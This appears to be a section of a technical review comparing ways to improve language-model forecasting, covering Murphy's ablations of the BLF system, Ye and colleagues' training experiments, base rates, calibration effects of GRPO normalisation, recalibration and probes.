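### What Murphy's ablations isolate

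Murphy ran versions of BLF on 400 past questions from ForecastBench. Half came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half asked whether a published figure, such as a share price or a temperature, would rise. Murphy gave these versions no market prices and did not recalibrate their forecasts. The table shows Brier scores converted from Murphy's rescaled score, 100 × (1 − √Brier).

| Version | Market questions | Dataset questions |
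|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.052 | 0.146 |
| Medium instead of high thinking budget | 0.051 | 0.147 |
| No belief record | 0.065 | 0.175 |
| No web search | 0.098 | 0.151 |
| One batch of searches, then reasoning | 0.045 | 0.231 |

Removing the belief record made forecasts significantly worse on both kinds of question. This is the best evidence from a forecasting system that structured deliberation helps when the model can search. However, the ablation removes the running probability, the lists for and against, and the open questions together, so the benefit could come from weighing both sides or merely from keeping a summary of a long search.

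Murphy's conclusion that the record matters almost as much as search holds only for the average of the two halves. On market questions, which call for judgment, search improved the Brier score by 0.046 and the record improved it by 0.012. Averaging five runs instead of one improved it by about 0.009, nearly as much as the record.

The larger effect on dataset questions is also doubtful. In Murphy's comparison of averaging methods, what appears to be the same uncalibrated system has a Brier score of 0.171 on those questions rather than 0.146. If 0.171 is the right baseline, removing the record made almost no difference. The two sets of results may treat temperature questions differently, because BLF normally answers those with a statistical formula instead of the language model.

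The last row of the table shows a test of whether alternating between searching and updating helps. On market questions, running five searches at once and then reasoning did slightly better than the full system, though not significantly. On dataset questions it did much worse than the full system. It also did worse there than the 0.162 scored by a model with no search or tools, so something other than the lack of step-by-step updating must have gone wrong.

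Murphy repeated the ablations on 113 Metaculus questions, this time applying Platt scaling to every version. This is close to the recalibration test that most studies of deliberation prompts omit. Removing the record raised the Brier score from 0.136 to 0.146, but the 95% intervals run from about 0.10 to 0.19, so the difference is far from established.

BLF also differs from a system that asks a model to deliberate over the final forecasts. Murphy tried giving the reasoning from all five runs to another model, which could search further before deciding, but this did worse than taking the mean of the five forecasts.

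### Supplying a base rate

In another experiment, Murphy gave the model a base rate for each dataset question, calculated from how often questions of that type had resolved "yes". This hardly changed BLF's score, presumably because the system could find better information about each question.

A model without search did much worse with the figure than without it:

| Forecast on dataset questions | Brier score |
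|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.162 |
| Base rate alone | 0.174 |
| Model given the base rate | 0.231 |
| Same, after recalibration for each type of source | 0.186 |

Murphy attributes the harm to the base rates being too general. But the model did worse with the base rate than the base rate did alone, so it must also have used the figure badly. Recalibration removed more than half of the harm, but the result was still worse than either source of information alone.

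In the 38-prompt trial, by contrast, asking the model to recall a base rate seemed to help slightly, perhaps because a recalled figure fits the question better than an average over a broad category. Murphy also cites a 2024 study by Pratt and colleagues in which base rates, decomposition and other techniques from expert forecasters failed to improve Google's PaLM 2 over a basic prompt. PaLM 2 appeared accurate because it leaned towards "no" on questions that mostly resolved "no".

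### Carrying notes from one date to the next

AlphaBet forecasts the same event on several dates, so Ye and colleagues could test a notebook similar to Murphy's belief record. One version of the model wrote down its probabilities, its evidence for and against each outcome, and its open questions, then read these notes at the next date. The other version started afresh each time. Ye and colleagues trained both versions the same way.

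The notebook did not help: the Brier score was 0.630 with it and 0.626 without it. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model had no incentive to write useful notes, because training rewarded each forecast separately and did not reward notes for improving later forecasts. The result doesn't contradict Murphy's, since both versions could still reason and search freely within a date. But it shows that writing down both sides of a question is not reliably useful in itself.

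### Surveys and scores for reasoning

Metaculus also asks bot makers how they built their systems. The main conclusion of *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, which covers autumn 2025, is that design choices matter much more once everyone uses leading models. *What AI forecasting strategy works best* compares the answers of 48 bot makers with their results in spring 2026.

These surveys are useful for finding ideas to test, but they can't isolate the effect of a prompt. Developers who write careful prompts may also pay for better search, use stronger models and fix more bugs. The autumn respondents were also mostly prize winners (29 of 39).

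FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, instead examines the reasoning that models write, using CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist from a training course for human forecasters. The ten letters stand for habits such as using comparison classes, hunting for information and considering other perspectives. FutureSearch scores each habit by its prominence in a piece of reasoning, from 10 for the most prominent to 1 for the least.

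Such a score measures how much a model emphasizes a habit relative to the others, not how well it applies that habit. The ten ranks always add up to 55, so a model's score for base rates can rise only if its score for another habit falls. A model could score 10 for comparison classes even if it chose a bad one.

Even if accurate models emphasised a particular habit, prompting for that habit might not improve forecasts. A stronger model may both forecast better and write more about base rates, without the writing causing the accuracy. Training cutoffs for the models on FutureSearch's board also range from June 2025 to May 2026, and FutureSearch warns that a later cutoff makes a model's research better targeted. The mix of questions could create a correlation too. Most of the wins that FutureSearch examined when checking Claude Opus 5 for foreknowledge were correct "no" forecasts on questions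 with a deadline, and any habit that makes a model sceptical will appear to improve its forecasts on such questions.

To test the habit itself, researchers would have to assign the instruction at random, keep the model and its evidence the same, and score the forecasts.

### Training compared with a better procedure

Training gives the largest measured gain among the alternatives to prompting. Ye and colleagues tested several approaches on one model, GLM-4.5-Air, with the same news archive. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the usual score on a yes-or-no question. FutureX is a second set of forecasting questions.

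| Approach | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| Untrained model | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Untrained model with BLF's procedure | 0.671 | 0.592 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |

Ye and colleagues trained the model on 1,028 resolved events. The model made 16 attempts at each question and date, and training reinforced the attempts whose Brier scores were better than the average of the 16. Training cut the Brier score by 0.105 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.084 on FutureX. BLF's procedure cut it by 0.060 and 0.020, respectively. Part of BLF's gain must come from averaging, because its score is for the mean forecast of four runs, while the other scores are averages of single-run scores.

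Even with research tools and instructions to deliberate, the untrained model did only slightly better on Forecast-Dojo than giving every outcome the same probability. The instructions were evidently not enough to make it a good forecaster, but there was no plain prompt for comparison, so it is unclear whether they helped or hurt.

Some of the gain from training could have come from better searching. To check, Ye and colleagues saved the articles each version found and had models forecast from them without tools.

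| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found by untrained model | Articles found by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

The trained model's articles improved every model's forecasts, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. With the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately, which deliberation prompts are also meant to improve.

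Part of this gain probably comes from correcting overconfidence. Without articles, the untrained model scored 0.801, worse than equal probabilities would have. Ye and colleagues did not recalibrate the untrained model, so the table can't show how much of the gain a fitted correction such as temperature scaling would have provided. It could not have provided all of the gain, because training also raised the share of questions on which the most probable outcome was right from 41.6% to 50.5%, and temperature scaling never changes which outcome is most probable.

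Ye and colleagues also applied OpenForecaster, a method that trains a model to answer from a fixed set of articles instead of searching. It improved the score on FutureX to 0.583 but worsened the score on Forecast-Dojo to 0.765. After this training, the model searched less and gave a probability only for its chosen answer, so the scoring spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outcomes.

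### How training can produce overconfidence

Training a model with a scoring rule can still produce miscalibrated forecasts, depending on how the training method uses the scores. GRPO, a common method, takes the scores for a group of attempts, subtracts the group's average from each one, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues left out the division and prove that including it can change the probabilities a model learns to report.

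Suppose the true chance of an event is 80% and the model's attempts vary slightly around that figure. If the event happens, the squared errors are near 0.2² and vary little between attempts. If it doesn't, they are near 0.8² and vary about four times as much. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives the first outcome four times the relative weight. This raises the effective odds from 4:1 to 16:1, so training pushes the model towards 94% instead of 80%.

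Ye and colleagues found this effect in practice. When they trained with a logarithmic score, the Brier score was 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The division mainly harmed calibration, and accuracy did not differ significantly. This 0.092 difference in Brier score is larger than the gain from BLF's whole procedure on the same questions.

### Recalibration and internal signals

The benefit of recalibration depends on how far off the forecasts are. On the 113 Metaculus questions, Platt scaling improved BLF's Brier score from 0.150 to 0.136, a gain at least as large as the one from the belief record. On ForecastBench, it made no significant difference to the full system. It helped far more, cutting the Brier score by 0.046, when a model without search had misused a base rate.

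Recalibration also takes much less computation than training. Fitting a curve takes almost none, while one of Ye and colleagues' training runs took about 62 hours on 136 high-end processors. Murphy fitted each correction on all the questions except the one being corrected, so the reported gains do not come from testing a curve on the same answers used to fit it. But the questions came from the same sources and period, so a correction fitted on them may not work for a new subject.

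Researchers can also estimate confidence by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. Unlike a recalibration curve, a probe can assign different probabilities to two answers that the model gives with the same stated confidence, so it could improve discrimination as well as calibration. A probe requires labelled outcomes and access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outside users. Neither Murphy nor Ye and colleagues compared a probe with a prompt, so we can't tell from their results which works better for forecasting.
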